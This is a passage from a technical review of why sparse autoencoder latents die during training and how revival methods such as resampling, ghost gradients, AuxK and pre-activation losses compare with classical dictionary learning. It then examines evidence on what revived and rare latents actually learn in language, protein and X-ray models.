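Pre-activations also depend on the length of the activation vector. Suppose one token's vector has length 10 and another's has length 1. A latent with a cosine of 0.2 to the long vector has a pre-activation of 2, while a latent with a cosine of 0.9 to the short one has only 0.9. BatchTopK ranks values across the whole batch, so it keeps the poorly aligned latent first. Latents that match short vectors may then never activate.

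*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) replaces the inner product with a cosine-based score whose dependence on token length is learned separately for each latent. In SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on Qwen3-8B without AuxK, the new score reduced the share of dead latents from 61% to 41% at layer 9, from 83% to 72% at layer 18 and from 78% to 28% at layer 27. On Gemma-2-2B, the share fell from 54–69% to at most 0.1%. Token length therefore explains nearly all the deaths in Gemma-2-2B but only some of those in Qwen3-8B.

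Differences in the length of encoder directions can also cause latents to die. When Naihin and Stambler used the cosine score but let these lengths vary freely, 93% of latents died at layer 27. The loss did not limit the lengths, so latents with long encoder directions could outscore others regardless of how well they matched the input.

### Why figures for language models disagree

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model for which they ran full training. Other groups report that most latents die, and the difference is largely due to the settings used.

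| Model and site | Latents | Active per token | Treatment | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large, middle layers (Simon and colleagues) | 8,192 | 64 | Best of several learning rates | 0% |
| GPT-2 (Gao and colleagues) | 2 million | 32 | No AuxK or parallel start | Up to 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream, layer 15 (Wang and colleagues) | 65,536 | 32 | No AuxK | 61% |
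| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream, layer 15 (Wang and colleagues) | 65,536 | 128 | No AuxK | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, residual stream (Naihin and Stambler) | 16,384 | 80 | No AuxK | 61–83% |
| Qwen3-8B, residual stream, layer 18 (Naihin and Stambler) | 65,536 | 80 | AuxK | 0% |

In the smaller GPT-2 SAE, the average latent fires on one token in 128, but in the larger one it fires on only about one in 65,000, so latents in the larger SAE have far fewer chances to receive a gradient.

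The definition of "dead" can't explain why Simon and colleagues found fewer dead latents than Gao and colleagues. Simon and colleagues used a window of 100,000 held-out tokens, a hundredth of the length Gao and colleagues used, and a shorter window should produce more dead latents.

Dictionary size isn't decisive either, because the SAEs on Qwen3-8B without AuxK were only twice as large as those of Simon and colleagues. The Qwen3-8B SAEs also had a centred start and encoder directions parallel to the decoder's, so neither an initial offset nor a mismatch is likely to explain their dead latents. Besides token length, short training may have contributed, because latents that are dead by TopK need time to return. These SAEs saw 50 million tokens, compared with about 410 million or more in the runs by Simon and colleagues.

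The result of zero dead latents therefore holds, but it comes from small dictionaries on three small models. It shows that language-model activations don't make dead latents inevitable, though it is weak evidence about SAEs with millions of latents. At that scale, Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 still had 7% dead latents with their full set of countermeasures.

### What classical preprocessing already covered

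Offsets and unequal variances were familiar problems in classical sparse coding. Sarawatula and Klindt note that whitening has been standard there since Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on image patches, and is also routine in independent component analysis, a related method for separating mixed signals. The constant grey atom that Aharon and colleagues fixed by hand in their face experiment played a similar role to b, since it represented the average brightness of each patch. SAE researchers have used centring inconsistently and mostly overlooked whitening.

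An offset does much less harm to a pursuit algorithm. Suppose every data point contains a large offset μ, and the dictionary has an atom along it. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects this atom first and subtracts its contribution, then chooses other atoms based only on what varies between data points. It can still select an atom that points away from μ, because coefficients can be negative. An SAE compares all its latents with the full activation at once and allows no negative values. The same dictionary could therefore work well with pursuit but have 98% of its latents dead in an SAE.

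K-SVD has no direct equivalent of death by ReLU, mismatched encoder directions or runaway encoder lengths, because it computes its codes from the atoms. Running a pursuit algorithm on a trained SAE's dictionary could help distinguish these encoder failures from poor atoms. If the algorithm often selects a dead latent's atom for new data and this lowers the error, the encoder is at fault. The test is more informative for latents that died late in training. A latent dead from the start still has its initial random atom, which would be of little use even with a perfect encoder.

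## How revival methods for sparse autoencoders work

For a dead latent to stay revived, its encoder must respond to some inputs and its atom must lower the error on those inputs. Otherwise, training soon pushes the latent back below zero. The first revival method for language-model SAEs overwrote both the encoder weights and the atom, much as K-SVD overwrites an unused atom. Later methods either keep the latent and add a loss term that lets gradient descent move it, or choose starting values so that few latents die.

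### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues introduced resampling in 2023 for their ReLU SAEs. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of training, they did the following:

1. They listed every latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. They computed the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, they drew one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
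4. They scaled the input to length one and made it the latent's new atom.
5. They gave the encoder the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder directions, and set its bias to zero.
6. They cleared Adam's running averages for the weights they had changed.

Resampling is a randomised version of K-SVD's clean-up rule, which always picks the worst-represented data point and so tends to copy outliers. If one of the 819,200 inputs had ten times the typical loss, K-SVD's rule would pick it first, but resampling would have only about a one in 8,000 chance of picking it for a given latent.

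Both methods copy a whole data point, including the concepts that live latents already cover. An input that combines 40 perpendicular concepts of equal strength has a cosine of only 0.16 with each. A residual made of five missing concepts has a cosine of 0.45 with each, so it would be a better starting point. A constant offset in the activations makes the copied inputs even worse starting points. If the offset is three times as large as the variation around it (γ = 3), two unprocessed inputs typically have a cosine of 0.9, so the resampled latents all start in nearly the same direction unless b already removes the offset.

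The short encoder in step 5 makes the new latent fire weakly at first, so it hardly disturbs the rest of the SAE. This works with ReLU, where any positive value counts as firing, but would work less well with TopK. If an input shares ten of its 40 concepts with the input the new latent was copied from, the new latent's value is only about a third of that of a live latent whose concept is active, so it would often not be among the k largest.

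Resampling also became less effective as SAEs grew. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that the share of dying latents rises with the size of the SAE, and that more than half can easily be dead in very large SAEs despite resampling. Resampling four times during training also can't revive latents that die after the fourth time.

A latent can also fire just often enough to pass the check. In a replication published with the 2023 work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, outside researcher Neel Nanda found no dead latents in his SAE. But more than half of its latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and a single input activated 95% of these rare latents. The rare latents had almost identical encoder directions, but their atoms looked random.

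According to Anthropic's later explanation, these latents never found a useful atom, so training lowered their values whenever they fired. Training removed nearly all their encoder weights except those on a few language model neurons that are always weakly active. Because the SAE subtracts b first, those neurons give the encoder a nearly constant input, and the remaining weights act as an extra negative bias. Anthropic blamed the L1 penalty for suppressing latents before they find a good direction.

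### Ghost gradients

In the same January 2024 update, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic replaced the occasional overwriting with a loss term that acts throughout training. It applies to latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens:

1. Compute the residual e as usual.
2. Run the dead latents on their own, with an exponential in place of ReLU, so that a latent with pre-activation p has the value exp(p).
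3. Scale their combined output to half the length of e.
4. Take the squared distance between this output and e, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

Both scaling factors count as constants in the gradient calculation. An exponential is always positive and its slope is never zero, so a latent receives some gradient however far its pre-activation is below zero. Jermyn and Templeton halved the length in step 3 so that the output would be too short, which should lead training to raise the pre-activations.

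However, that reasoning holds only if the output points roughly in the direction of the residual e. For a single dead latent whose unit-length atom makes an angle φ with e, lengthening the output reduces its distance to e only if cos φ is greater than ½, that is, φ is below 60°. A random atom in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the residual, so the gradient lowers the latent's pre-activation until the atom has turned towards the residuals. With many dead latents, some pre-activations can rise while others fall, but raising them all together helps only if the latents' combined output lies within 60° of e.

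In early experiments, the SAEs had very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents. The extra pass roughly doubled the computation, but Jermyn and Templeton still considered it worthwhile for very large SAEs because resampling left so many of their latents dead.

The gains from ghost gradients didn't last. In February 2024, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, so part of the benefit had come from applying the extra gradient to latents that were not dead. Ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer language models, but in initial experiments they made little difference on larger ones. In March, Anthropic reported that several earlier improvements no longer helped after other changes and bug fixes.

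By April, Anthropic had dropped both resampling and ghost gradients because its new training setup ended with fewer than 1% of latents dead, meaning they had not activated on any of 10 million inputs. Neither method lowered the loss further. In the new setup, atoms could have any length, and the sparsity penalty multiplied each latent's value by the length of its atom. The encoder started as a copy of the decoder, and the penalty rose from zero over the first 5% of training. The team had not tested every change separately, so it is unclear which ones kept the latents alive.

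They used this setup for SAEs with up to several million latents. It may not be enough for larger SAEs, because only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, from the same year, were alive.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues simplified ghost gradients for TopK SAEs. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, works as follows:

1. Flag every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
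2. For each input, keep the largest values among the flagged latents. The number kept is a power of two near half the dimension of the activations, such as 512 for GPT-2.
3. Decode these values into an estimate ê of the residual e.
4. Add α‖e − ê‖² to the loss, usually with α = 1/32.

AuxK reuses the pre-activations that the encoder has already computed, so it adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training. It doesn't use an exponential or scale down the output. In the largest runs, the AuxK loss was very occasionally an invalid number (NaN), and it was set to zero on those steps.

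Gao and colleagues report up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% with AuxK and encoder directions that start parallel to the atoms. However, the 90% comes from an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2, and the 7% from one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The group lacked the resources to train the larger SAE to convergence. The GPT-2 experiment is the fairer test. In that experiment, with either measure or both, the number of dead latents rose early and then generally fell for the rest of training.

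On GPT-2, the ReLU baseline SAEs used four rounds of resampling instead of AuxK and generally had as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer. AuxK's advantage over resampling is that it works continuously and suits TopK, not simply that it leaves fewer latents dead.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings for medical search. In an SAE with 9,216 latents and k = 64, AuxK reportedly cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 (29%) to 38 (0.4%). This dictionary is small by the standards of language-model SAEs, and each input represents an entire query or passage instead of a single token.

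The closest classical method is Schnass's search for replacement atoms, which also learns from residuals. In her algorithm, each residual trains only the candidate that matches it best, so the candidates tend to specialise. AuxK instead lets hundreds of dead latents reconstruct the same residual together. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and 512 random atoms with coefficients of either sign can reproduce two-thirds of the squared length of a typical residual, even if none of them resembles a missing concept. Nonnegative coefficients are less flexible, but the auxiliary code is still much denser than the main code, which had 32 active latents in the GPT-2 experiment. A single residual may contain several missing concepts, and AuxK does little to make the dead latents learn them separately before becoming active again.

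AuxK can also reduce its loss on an input to zero without reviving the dead latent. Suppose two unit-length features have an inner product of ½, one live latent points midway between them, and each code can use only one latent (k = 1). When the first feature is active, the live latent has a value of 0.87 and leaves a residual of length 0.5. A dead latent that learns this residual perfectly has a value of 0.5. The auxiliary loss on that input is then zero, but the live latent is still selected because its value is larger. AuxK trains the dead latent's value to match the size of the residual, but the latent is used again only if its value exceeds the k-th largest. This is easier when k is larger, because the weakest selected latent often has a small value.

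Latents for rare concepts can be wrongly flagged as dead. If a concept occurs once in 100 million tokens, even a latent that detects it perfectly will go 10 million tokens without firing, and so be flagged, about 90% of the time. AuxK then trains the latent on the residual of any input where its pre-activation is positive and large enough, which may pull it away from its concept. Gao and colleagues note that the 10-million-token window sets a rough lower limit on how often a latent can fire. Classical rules that replace any atom below a minimum level of use have the same weakness.

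### Latents that AuxK can't reach

Gao and colleagues' code applies ReLU as well as TopK. If AuxK also applies ReLU, a latent with a negative pre-activation has a value of zero in the auxiliary code, so neither its encoder nor its atom receives a gradient. Simon and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that AuxK can therefore train latents that are dead because of TopK, but not those that are dead because of ReLU.

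Their synthetic experiments at first seemed to show the reverse, because at γ = 20 AuxK made little difference to how quickly latents recovered from death by TopK but clearly reduced the number dead by ReLU. It did so by preventing new deaths by ReLU, not by reviving latents that had already died that way. During the turnover early in training, the threshold for the top k falls and some live latents drop below zero. AuxK gives flagged latents a gradient while their pre-activations are still positive, which helps keep them positive.

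AuxK prevented nearly all of these new deaths at γ = 20 but almost none at γ = 30, because the threshold fell too steeply there. Most latents dead by ReLU at γ = 30 had been dead since the start, so preventing new deaths could address only a small part of the problem. These initially dead latents depend on b to recover, and AuxK did not noticeably speed up the learning of b at any γ from 8 to 50.

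The pattern is similar in the protein model ESM3. In the middle layer where centring prevented almost all deaths, AuxK lowered the share of dead latents only from about 75% to 25%, where it levelled off. This layer has a γ of about 8, for which the formula for death by ReLU predicts that about 30% of latents start out below zero on every input. AuxK left close to that share dead, as one would expect if it could not revive such latents. In the worst models tested, at least 75% of latents stayed dead even with AuxK.

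Two of the group's synthetic results at γ = 40 are harder to reconcile with each other. In one experiment, after about 800,000 steps, AuxK brought the number of dead latents close to the level achieved by centring. In another, with 8,192 latents, more than 84% were dead at every learning rate except the highest, with or without AuxK. The first result fits the explanation poorly, since about 46% of latents should start out dead by ReLU at this γ. Dictionary size may account for the difference, because the group's synthetic SAEs normally had only 100 latents.

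Removing the ReLU from AuxK would not reliably revive dead latents. A latent with a value of −2 could reduce the auxiliary loss by turning its atom away from the residual, because a negative multiple of that atom would then point towards the residual. The latent might then never become positive. Ghost gradients avoid this because the exponential is always positive. But the exponential is much smaller for latents far below zero. At a pre-activation of −10, it is about 1/22,000 of its value at zero. Adam may offset much of this imbalance because it rescales each parameter's steps separately.

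### Losses that act before the ReLU

A more direct approach is to raise the pre-activation itself. In January 2025, Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic described a "pre-act loss" for SAEs in which each latent has a learned threshold θ. A pre-activation p above θ passes through unchanged, and anything lower becomes zero. For every latent and every input, the loss adds

λ · max(0, θ − p) · ‖d‖,

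where d is the latent's atom. The term is zero when the latent fires, and otherwise it raises p and lowers θ. (The printed formula has the latent's output in place of p. Taken literally, this would leave a silent latent's encoder without a gradient, which doesn't fit the name.)

The coefficient λ is 0.000003. It has to be small because the term applies on every token where a latent is inactive, which is 9,999 out of 10,000 tokens for a latent that fires once in 10,000. The size of λ hardly matters for a dead latent, because no other term gives its encoder a gradient, and Adam moves a parameter with a small, steady gradient by about one learning rate per step. At Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.0002, the bias rises by 1 in about 5,000 steps.

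The term also changes the encoder direction. If a latent is inactive on every input, the average gradient moves its encoder towards the average input. When the activations have a large offset, this counters the negative constant part that killed the latent, so the loss should help at high γ, where AuxK does not. When the activations are centred, the average input is zero, so only the bias and threshold change.

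In both cases, the gradient is independent of the reconstruction error. A latent with a useless atom therefore rises just as fast as one with a good atom, though the reconstruction loss may push the useless one down again as soon as it fires. With a large offset, the encoders of the rescued latents also gain a shared component along the mean, which makes them more alike. Conerly and colleagues called the loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but published no death rates.

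*Handling Dead Codes in SAEs*, a guide from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a simpler version, which averages the pre-activations of all latents that did not fire in the current batch, multiplies the average by a small constant such as 0.001, and subtracts the result from the loss. The guide warns that too large a constant can create spurious or overly active latents, and suggests reducing it to zero once dictionary use has stabilised. It reports no results either.

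A single batch is a very short window. With 4,096 tokens per batch, a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens is silent in 96% of batches. Much of the upward pressure therefore acts on latents that fire rarely but are not dead.

These losses most resemble the classical rules for equal use. As its bias rises, a latent first fires on the inputs that its encoder already matches best. This is similar to Perrinet's method, which selects an atom when its coefficient ranks high relative to its own history. But Perrinet's coefficients come from the atom itself, so a high rank means the atom fits the data point. In an SAE, a good match with the encoder does not guarantee that the atom will lower the error.

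### Equal firing rates at the start

Conerly and colleagues also set the encoder biases before training so that every latent fires equally often. They pass a sample of the data through the encoder and choose each latent's bias so that it fires on a fraction 10,000/n of the inputs, where n is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are then active on each input, whatever the size of the dictionary. In an SAE with a million latents, each one fires on 1% of inputs, or about 330 times in a batch of 32,768. With 34 million latents, it is about ten times per batch. (The rule makes sense only for dictionaries with more than 10,000 latents.)

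Each latent has its own bias, so this initialization cancels the constant part of every pre-activation. The ReLU therefore leaves no latent dead at the start, even at high γ. The initialization also compensates for differences in variance by giving latents along low-variance directions biases that let them fire as often as latents along high-variance directions.

Latents that fire at equal rates can still respond to the same inputs. Suppose all activations lie on a line, y = su. Then every latent whose encoder has a positive inner product with u fires on the same inputs, those with the largest s, and every other latent fires on those with the smallest s. All the latents are alive, but they have only two firing patterns. The biases would help less under TopK, where latents along high-variance directions still tend to have the largest values.

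In classical sparse coding, Perrinet's rule and the quotas of Sandin and Martin-del-Campo similarly equalized how often atoms were used, but did so throughout training. Anthropic's version equalizes firing rates only at the start and then lets them diverge, so latents for rare concepts don't have to fire as often as latents for common ones. It can't correct an imbalance that develops later, which is one reason to combine it with the pre-act loss.

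The sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises steadily throughout training, so latents lose their many early activations gradually. Users of classical sparse coding did something similar when atoms stayed unused, starting with a weak penalty and strengthening it. Anthropic considers setting the initial firing rate important for avoiding dead latents, but this is its judgement rather than the result of a published comparison.

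### What the classical methods checked

| SAE method | Trigger | Closest classical method | What the SAE version lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | No firing for 12,500 steps | K-SVD's worst-represented data point | Test for similar atoms |
| Ghost gradients | No firing for 2 million tokens | Schnass's residual candidates | Separate clusters, count of matches, test for similar atoms |
| AuxK | No firing for 10 million tokens | Schnass's residual candidates | The same three |
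| Pre-activation losses | Silent on one input or one batch | Rules for equal use | Link between the encoder's response and the atom's fit |
| Firing-rate start | Once, before training | Rules for equal use | Correction during training |

K-SVD's clean-up replaced one of any two atoms that became too similar, and Schnass rejected candidates that resembled an atom already in the dictionary. None of the SAE methods checks for similar latents in this way. If one missing concept accounts for a fifth of the sampling weight in a round of resampling, about 200 of 1,000 resampled latents start from inputs that contain it, and nothing in the procedure stops them from converging on the same atom. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that its 2023 setup often produced many nearly identical latents at large widths. This shows that large SAEs needed a similarity check, but the team didn't trace the duplicates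 to resampling.

Checking whether revived atoms duplicate live ones takes too little compute to justify skipping the test. Comparing 1,000 revived atoms with a million live ones takes about as many multiplications as encoding 1,000 tokens, and a single one of Gao and colleagues' training batches contained 131,072 tokens. Choosing which vectors to compare is harder. The ultra-rare latents in Nanda's SAE had almost the same encoder direction but unrelated atoms, so a classical test, which compares only atoms, would not have flagged any of them. An SAE needs the test on both encoder directions and atoms, and even then a high cosine can come from two distinct but similar concepts.

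AuxK also lacks Schnass's count of matches. She added a candidate only if it matched more residuals than noise would explain, which allowed the dictionary to stop growing. AuxK keeps training dead latents on the residual even if only noise remains, so it can't show whether a dictionary is already large enough.

### Current recipes

The two lines of work from 2024 have continued separately. Anthropic's 2025 recipe combines learned thresholds with the firing-rate start, the pre-act loss and a penalty that rises throughout training. Many other groups still build on the work of Gao and colleagues. Bouchacourt and Brison, for example, make the same choices that Gao and colleagues made two years earlier. They start b at the geometric median of the data, initialise the decoder as the transpose of the encoder, scale the atoms to length one, and leave the encoder and decoder free to diverge during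 training.

Most newer methods act before training or change the optimiser. Simon and colleagues recommend starting the bias b at the geometric median for most models, and whitening when a few directions hold nearly all the variance. Wang and colleagues start the atoms inside the active subspace and use SparseAdam. Some practitioners also report fewer dead latents with the Muon or Signum optimiser, or when k starts large and falls linearly during training.

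Centring and AuxK work well together because they address different causes of dead latents. Centring prevents the ReLU deaths caused by an offset, and AuxK can train latents that have positive pre-activations but never reach the top k. Naihin and Stambler's Qwen3-8B results are consistent with this. Most latents died with a centred start alone, but none died at layer 18 once AuxK was added.

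## What revived latents learn

A latent counts as alive if it fires on anything at all, so a method can eliminate dead latents without adding any concepts to the dictionary. According to Shi and colleagues, the share of live latents measures how much of the dictionary is in use, but showing that those latents match the model's features takes further tests. Such tests, which use concepts people have already labelled or artificial data with known features, have given mixed results.

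### More concepts in a protein model

The best evidence that reducing dead latents can help an SAE capture more concepts comes from the protein model ESM3. Simon and colleagues took 187 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, and counted a concept as captured if at least one latent detected it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the concept's occurrences that the latent detects. Each SAE had 16 active latents per token.

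| Latents | Concepts captured, ordinary start | Concepts captured, centred start |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured more concepts than the uncentred one with 8,192, but the two may have had about the same number of working latents. When the group trained SAEs on the same layer with 64 active latents, only about 1,400 to 2,000 of the 8,192 uncentred latents were alive. The estimate assumes that a similar number died with the 16 active latents used in this comparison.

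Roughly half of the extra latents that centring kept alive also had some coherent meaning, by one measure. The group scored each latent by how similar its strongest inputs were according to a separate protein model. Without centring, about 1,500 of 8,192 latents scored above zero, roughly as many as were alive. With centring, about 5,000 did, and since almost no latents were dead, some 3,000 live ones still scored zero.

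The concept counts are better for comparing SAEs than for judging how complete one is. Simon and colleagues started with 833 concepts and kept the 187 that an earlier analysis had detected at least moderately well in a related model, ESM2. The best SAE captured 127 concepts, which is 68% of the shorter list but 15% of the full one, and nobody tested the 646 they dropped.

Layer normalisation gave a very different result on the same model. This preprocessing step rescales each token's activation vector separately, so a coordinate that is large on every token stays large. It cut the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than the untreated baseline. Simon and colleagues don't explain why, and they leave the effect of layer normalisation on training as an open question.

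Their artificial data show the same split. With a large offset (γ = 40), the true features' best matches averaged 0.97 with the atoms of a centred SAE and 0.38 with those of an uncentred one. The data had 50 dimensions and the SAEs normally had 100 latents. 100 random atoms would score about 0.35, so the uncentred SAE had learned almost nothing about the true features. Layer normalisation made recovery worse here too.

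### Live latents that respond to token length

Death counts are even less informative once AuxK has brought them close to zero. Naihin and Stambler compared standard SAEs with their cosine-scored version, in which the length of a token's activation vector matters less. Both kinds had 65,536 latents and were trained with AuxK on layer 18 activations from Qwen3-8B for 500 million tokens. At least 99% of latents were alive in each, and both explained 77% of the variance.

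The group then used sparse probing, which picks the single latent that best predicts a labelled concept and measures its accuracy. Accuracy averaged 0.667 for the standard SAE and 0.813 for the cosine version across eight datasets, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. The largest differences were in detecting languages and computer code, but the gap was still 9.1 points without those tasks. The standard SAE did better on sentiment, by 3.5 points.

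To find the source of the gap, they paired latents that fired on the same tokens and had similar atoms. Only 8,661 of the standard SAE's latents had a counterpart in the cosine SAE. When each SAE could use only its paired latents, the gap in one representative run fell from 14.9 points to 2.0. So most of the gap came from concepts that the standard SAE had no good latent for, even though nearly all of its latents were alive.

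The other 55,789 latents of the standard SAE mostly responded to long activation vectors. The quarter of tokens with the longest vectors accounted for 86% of their firings, compared with 25% for a latent that ignored length. Naihin and Stambler conclude that only 13.4% of the live latents represent a direction. But that figure is the share with a counterpart in the cosine SAE, and about 85% of the cosine SAE's latents had no counterpart either. Separately trained SAEs usually share well under half their latents. The concentration on long vectors is better evidence that the standard SAE's unpaired latents don't represent directions, because the cosine SAE's unpaired latents didn't show it. Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that the standard SAE's unpaired latents may carry information that the eight tasks don't measure.

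In smaller SAEs without AuxK, the cosine score prevented almost all deaths on Gemma-2-2B but cut the dead share only from 83% to 72% at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. With AuxK on, however, it improved probing by 3.4 points on Gemma and by 10.9 points at that layer of Qwen3-8B. Gemma should have gained more if dead latents were the main reason for missing concepts. The two models differ in other ways, but the number of dead latents doesn't predict the number of missing concepts.

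Most live latents in both designs were also hard to describe. In an automated interpretability test of 1,000 latents per SAE, only 19% to 21% passed, and the cosine version did no better.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a latent can be alive without having learned what to fire on. It trained some SAEs with the encoder frozen at its random starting values, and only 1% of their latents were dead, compared with 0.1% under full training. Roughly 30% of the live latents still had an interpretability score above 0.7. A random direction can apparently pick out related text often enough to look meaningful, so even a good description of a latent is weak evidence that it learned a concept.

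### When the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* avoids incomplete labels by generating activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features differ in frequency, form hierarchies and tend to occur in certain combinations. The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents, so each SAE can represent at most a quarter of the features individually.

Across SAE designs, the number of dead latents was only weakly related to how well the SAE recovered the true features. SAEs that select latents one at a time, as classical matching pursuit does, had no dead latents in any setting. They also reconstructed the data best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When the benchmark packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. They were using accidental overlaps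 between features to reduce the error, so part of what their latents learned was noise.

Matryoshka SAEs had the most dead latents when few latents were active per input, but they had the best recovery overall. They train nested groups of latents, such as the first 128 and the first 512, to each reconstruct the input alone, which encourages the smallest group to learn general concepts. The best version detected its matched features with an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

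Within the Matryoshka design, fewer dead latents did go with better latents. Ordinary AuxK trains every dead latent on the residual of the full SAE, but the benchmark used a version that trains the dead latents in each group on that group's residual. Fewer latents died, and recovery improved, most of all when few latents were active. However, the change also gave the dead latents a better training target, so the improvement may not be due to having fewer of them.

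Some of the "dead" latents in this benchmark still fired occasionally, but they could not have been correct detectors of rare features. The rarest true feature occurs in about five of every 10,000 samples, so a correct latent for it would fire about 500 times in the million samples used to count dead latents. A latent that fires far less often must have learned something else, such as an accidental combination. In a language model, nobody knows how rare the rarest concept is, so a latent that almost never fires could be either a failure or a correct detector.

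### Rare or dead?

Even a perfect latent for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of counting as dead under a 10-million-token window. More generally, if a concept occurs independently on each token with probability p, its latent stays silent for N tokens with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

The table gives this probability for several concepts and windows. Bricken and colleagues used the longest window for resampling. The shortest comes from *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, in which Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays.

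| Concept occurs once in | Silent for 100,000 tokens | Silent for 10 million tokens | Silent for 102 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 90% | 0.005% | Almost never |
| 10 million tokens | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 100 million tokens | 99.9% | 90% | 36% |
| 1 billion tokens | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

False alarms are more likely in real text because a document about an obscure subject tends to mention it repeatedly. If the concept that occurs once per 100 million tokens always appears ten times in the same document, such a document occurs on average only once per billion tokens. The latent then has a 99% chance of not firing in a span of 10 million tokens.

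After a false alarm, the revival method alters a latent that didn't need reviving. Resampling does the most damage because it overwrites the latent completely. With a 36% chance of being flagged at each of four checks, a correct latent that existed from the start would have an 83% chance of being overwritten at least once.

AuxK works more gradually. A run of one billion tokens with batches of 131,072 has about 7,600 training steps. The concept occurs about ten times, so its latent gets at most ten useful updates. The latent is flagged as dead for about 6,900 steps, and on each of them AuxK can train it on whatever the live latents have missed, but only if its value is positive and among the largest of the flagged latents. This is quite possible in a TopK SAE, where competition keeps the latent silent even if its bias isn't strongly negative. The low weight of the AuxK loss does little to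 protect the latent from this training, because the latent has no other gradient while it is silent, and Adam rescales small gradients.

The latent moves further if the residuals pull it in a consistent direction. A unit vector in 768 dimensions has entries of about 0.036 in magnitude. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a steady pull could change an entry by that much in about 360 steps. If the pull changed direction at random at each step, 6,900 steps would move an entry by only about 0.008, and the latent would mostly keep its meaning. Residuals with a common pattern, such as another missing concept, are therefore more likely to change the latent's meaning.

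No published experiment appears to have measured how often revival ruins a correct rare latent. Testing this on artificial data would take fairly little compute, because the false-alarm rate depends only on the window length relative to the average gap between the feature's occurrences. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 samples and a window of 10,000 give the same 90% chance of a false alarm. In a standard *SynthSAEBench* run of 200 million samples, this feature would occur about 2,000 times, which should be enough to learn it first and then see whether AuxK pulls its latent away.

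The same calculation implies that an SAE with a very low death count has few latents for very rare concepts. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and counted dead latents over a window of 10 million activations. At most three latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint. If one of these SAEs had contained ten correct latents for concepts that occur once in 100 million activations, about nine of them should have been counted as dead. These SAEs therefore had almost no latents for concepts this rare. An SAE with many such latents would have a noticeable death count under the same window, even if every latent worked perfectly.

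AuxK also trains each dead latent more often when few are dead. In these SAEs, it trains up to 256 dead latents per input. When thousands are dead, a rare but correct latent may seldom rank high enough to be included. When only three are dead, each one is included whenever its value is positive.

### What rare latents look like

The rarest latents that researchers have examined, in the cluster that Bricken and colleagues found, were mostly meaningless. Uncommon latents that fire much more often than these are more promising.

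In the X-ray model, Bouzid and colleagues found a latent that fired on only 159 of 500,000 tokens (0.03%). Its description, "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (a raised half of the muscle below the lungs), predicted its firing with an F1 of 0.97. Some of the most frequent latents did much worse, including one that fired on 99.3% of tokens and had an F1 of 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Across the whole SAE, the group found no correlation between how often a latent fired and how well they could describe it.

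That F1 score comes from a test with about as many firing as silent examples, which inflates the score for a rare latent. If the description also fit 1% of the tokens on which the latent is silent, the score in a balanced test would barely drop. But in the full sample of 500,000 tokens, the description would fit about 5,000 silent tokens, many more than the 159 on which the latent fires. The latent could then be missing most cases of a raised hemidiaphragm.

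The X-ray SAE also shows that a dictionary can have few dead latents and still be mostly hard to interpret. Bouzid and colleagues trained it with AuxK, and 99.5% of its 16,384 latents fired often enough to interpret. But 46% scored below 0.5 for interpretability, and only 1.8% scored above 0.75. Their method probably understates the number of meaningful latents, because the language model that wrote the descriptions was given only text. They also accidentally reversed the sizes of the nested groups in their Matryoshka SAE, which seems to have made the latents slightly less interpretable.

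*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for less frequent latents in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Almost no latent in the high-frequency band was clearly interpretable. In a lower band, from the 20th to the 60th percentile of firing frequency, a judge picked the odd example out of five better than chance for 61 of 141 latents. About seven would pass by luck at the significance level used. The sample left out the rarest fifth of latents.

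These results are evidence that a low firing rate is not in itself a defect. They don't show that extremely rare latents are useful, because the hemidiaphragm latent fired about 3,000 times as often as the latents in the meaningless cluster.

### New concepts, splits and blends

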